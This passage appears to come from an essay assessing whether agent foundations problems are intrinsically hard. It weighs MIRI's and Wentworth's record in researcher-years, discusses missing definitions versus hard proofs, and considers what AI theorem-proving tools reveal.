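| A tractable problem takes 200 researcher-years on average | 81.8% | 92.3% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Nobody can ever solve a hard problem | 44.6% | 100% | 2.2 to 1 |

The result depends much more on how quickly one expects to solve a tractable problem than on whether a hard problem is very hard or impossible. MIRI's record is strong evidence that the problem is hard if a good team should solve a tractable one in five years, but almost no evidence if that normally takes fifty. With the original rates, it would take about 165 researcher-years of failure to reach odds of 20 to 1, or about 41 years for a team of four.

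The calculation also treats agent foundations as one unsolved problem, although researchers did find logical induction. If that counts as one success in 40 researcher-years, the record favours "tractable" by about 5 to 1. Treating each question separately avoids this but leaves less evidence about each. If the four researchers had divided their time equally among four questions, each would have received ten researcher-years, and failure on any one question would favour "hard" by only 1.2 to 1.

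### Ten to twenty original attempts

The analysis so far treats every researcher-year as a fresh attempt, but attempts may overlap. The commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update who estimated that only 10 to 20 people had original lines of attack also thought that many of them started from similar ideas. That estimate covered all of alignment, so the number of such people in agent foundations is presumably smaller.

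The commenter compared them to physicists in the late 1800s, who believed so firmly in absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the main ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, even after Einstein had published it. The commenter wrote that people who all share a wrong assumption can think progress is impossible when it is only hard.

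Suppose there is an even chance that everyone in the field shares a mistaken assumption that would stop them from solving even a tractable problem. After 40 researcher-years, a tractable problem would then still be open 72% of the time and a hard one 96% of the time, so the ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.3 and the evidence is considerably weaker. More years of the same kind of work would never raise the ratio to 2, because a tractable problem would always have at least a 50% chance of staying open.

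The commenter therefore wanted more people who start from different assumptions, and worried that the field was moving towards policy and established research agendas instead. At least one part of the field still has few researchers. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full time on the problem Wentworth made his priority.

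Slow progress alone doesn't show that the problems are hard, because few people worked on them. But difficulty may also be one reason there were so few. If capable people gave up on these questions without leaving any record, the count of 40 researcher-years omits some real failures, and the problems are harder than the calculation suggests. The ether example also suggests that having a parent discipline might not have been enough. Physics had plenty of trained people and good laboratories, yet physicists were taught the wrong assumption for decades.

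### Wentworth's forecast and his later reports

Wentworth later worked directly on the general theory, so his results are a small test of his argument. In 2021 he expected alignment research to settle on a shared set of questions and tools within about five years. He also hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in the first half of 2022.

In *The Plan 2022 Update*, Wentworth (2022) revealed that he had privately estimated eight years for the whole plan, with about three for the core concepts of agent foundations and five for getting the theory to work in practice. He thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead. Theory had gone much faster than expected and practice a little slower, which he recognised could mean the theory was losing touch with reality. He and a colleague had tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and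 off by simple rules, but this "basically did not work". A more limited calculation in an image-generating network went well.

The main theoretical result came in 2023, when Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell defined "natural latents", which are meant to capture the high-level facts that very different minds would all find useful. The temperature of a gas that has settled down has both properties of a natural latent. First, the information is repeated in many places, so a thermometer can find it from almost any part of the container. Second, once someone knows the temperature, measuring the molecules in one corner tells them almost nothing more about those in a distant corner. Collisions between molecules quickly wipe out nearly all other information about where they started, so even a superintelligence with slightly imperfect measurements would end up describing the gas by its energy,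 volume and number of molecules.

Wentworth and Lorell then spent three or four months trying to build an image editor on this theory, hoping it would let people change a picture in ways that felt natural, such as moving one person's head. The editor worked poorly and taught them little, and they came to see the project as a major mistake. Several weeks on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable. At the end of 2024 Wentworth wrote that he had largely given up hope of the field settling on a shared approach soon, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell thought they would need to be three or four times as productive to be roughly on track. Even so, he said their results far exceeded what he would have expected from two people in 2020.

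A year later, Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, suggested that natural latents were arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone had on the core problem. He was looking for the next one and called the search "wide open". The theory specified which information a high-level description needs, but not how to represent it or how to find the laws that connect its parts. One reader, who said they had not followed the work closely since mid-2024, thought Wentworth was making little progress by his own standards and accused him of jumping from a few examples to a general theory.

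The three years Wentworth allowed for the core concepts ended in 2024, and those concepts were still incomplete in late 2025. The eight years he allowed for the whole plan run until 2029. Two people working for four years would make eight researcher-years. With the rates used for MIRI, failure after that much work favours "hard" by less than 1.2 to 1. It is stronger evidence against Wentworth's forecast. If two people should have needed three years, or six researcher-years, failure after eight favours "hard" over that forecast by about 4 to 1. Aiming directly at a general theory has produced a useful definition, but not the fast progress he predicted in 2021.

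### Hard to prove or hard to define

A problem can be hard because nobody can prove a clearly stated claim, or because nobody has found the right claim to prove. Soares named the inherent difficulty of the domain as one possible reason the 2017 programme failed, but he could have meant either kind of difficulty. Wentworth's difficulties since 2023 have mostly not been with proofs.

Wentworth's *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) gives an example of how a proof can be easy when the definition is hard. Engineers want to stop a secure device from leaking information through stray radio signals. They might require the radio signal to have zero correlation with the signals inside the device. But suppose the internal signal is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the radio broadcasts its square. The correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up a 0 knows the internal signal. The engineers can therefore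 prove that their device meets the requirement even though it leaks information.

Claude Shannon's mutual information fixes this. It measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another, however the two are related, and here it is about 0.92 bits. If it is zero, even the cleverest eavesdropper can learn nothing from the radio signal. The proof is short, and Shannon's achievement was finding the quantity. Wentworth wants equally good definitions for agency, and he warns that inexperienced theorists' most common mistake is making up an ad hoc mathematical definition.

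He had run into the problem himself some years earlier, when he looked for a simple probabilistic model of the world inside equations that describe how *E. coli* swims towards food. The mathematics was easy enough to solve, but tiny changes in the numbers produced completely different answers. His definition had left out something that people rely on when they see a bacterium as an agent, and he still didn't know everything that was missing.

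Mathematicians describe the same division of labour in their own work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls his second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove". Once the preliminary ideas are in place, the proof takes a few pages. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes judging a mathematician's contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce. The remainder includes choosing the problem, reformulating it and creating concepts.

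Some limits in agent foundations are theorems, such as Löb's, and no better definition will remove them. But most of the field's open questions still lack the right definitions. Nobody has a precise conjecture about logical counterfactuals that only needs a proof, and philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem for reasons that have little to do with missing proofs. This kind of difficulty is also harder to separate from the other explanations for slow progress. If good mathematicians have failed to prove a conjecture for decades, it is probably hard. A missing definition may be just as hard to find, or researchers may keep choosing bad definitions because nothing shows them that they are bad.

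### AI systems as a test

AI systems that prove research-level theorems make it possible to test this distinction. If agent foundations moved slowly because its proofs were hard, these systems should speed it up a great deal. If the obstacle was finding the right concepts, the systems should help much less, unless they can find concepts too.

AI systems have become very good at proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 350 AI-generated mathematical findings. According to Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, one mathematician said that a person who had produced one of the proofs would have won an instant Fields Medal, though some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous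 conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so mathematicians knew what would count as an answer. Agent foundations researchers could use Lean to check a theorem about embedded agents, but they can't use it to check whether their definition of an agent is good. Even in mathematics, some people think the emphasis on proof has gone too far. In an October lecture reported in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the Fields Medallist Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends.

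In March 2026 a LessWrong user asked whether anyone was using AI for agent foundations, and whether it could search for insights as well as theorems. A colleague of Lorell's, apparently Wentworth, answered in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026) that Lorell tried to hand part of the work to a language model about once a day. The models were most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", for finding known results relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined such results into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. They were almost always useless on anything new, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

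Someone later asked whether Fable and Sol, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had changed this. The questioner hadn't noticed much difference but admitted they had become lazy about testing. One reply said that AI had dramatically sped up the pair's programming and could write simple experiments well, but was still mostly a better search engine for other work. Another said that it was too early to tell, that Fable and Sol were clearly better at what older models already did fairly well, and that tests of both were continuing.

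This is what one would expect if the main obstacle is conceptual. It also tests part of the parent-discipline explanation, though only part, because a language model can't supply students, jobs or an audience. A model that finds relevant results in other fields does provide some of what MIRI lacked in 2016, when reviewers kept naming literature that its papers had missed. If missing literature had been the main obstacle, daily access to such a tool should have made a large difference to the theory, but *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* describes only a modest one.

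The reports come from one small team, and the models its members used were probably weaker at mathematics than the unreleased system behind OpenAI's October findings. Other researchers may have had better results. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), an October post on LessWrong, uses games between a person's present and future selves to study how people undermine their own plans. It changes a standard test of whether a player could gain by departing from a plan at a single step. According to the post, the mathematics was developed with substantial AI help. This shows that AI can already contribute to theory close to agent foundations, at least after someone has chosen a question and a framework.

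A model's failure to produce new concepts may also reflect the limits of the model more than the difficulty of the field. Comparing agent foundations with other subjects would help to separate the two. If future systems begin to find good concepts in physics or economics but still fail on agency, the case for intrinsic difficulty will be much stronger. To make this comparison, researchers would have to recognise a good concept when a system offered one. Wentworth expects this to be the bottleneck, and compares people who hand alignment research to AI with a client in a comedy sketch who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other. A better draughtsman wouldn't help, because the client doesn't know enough to see what is wrong with the order.
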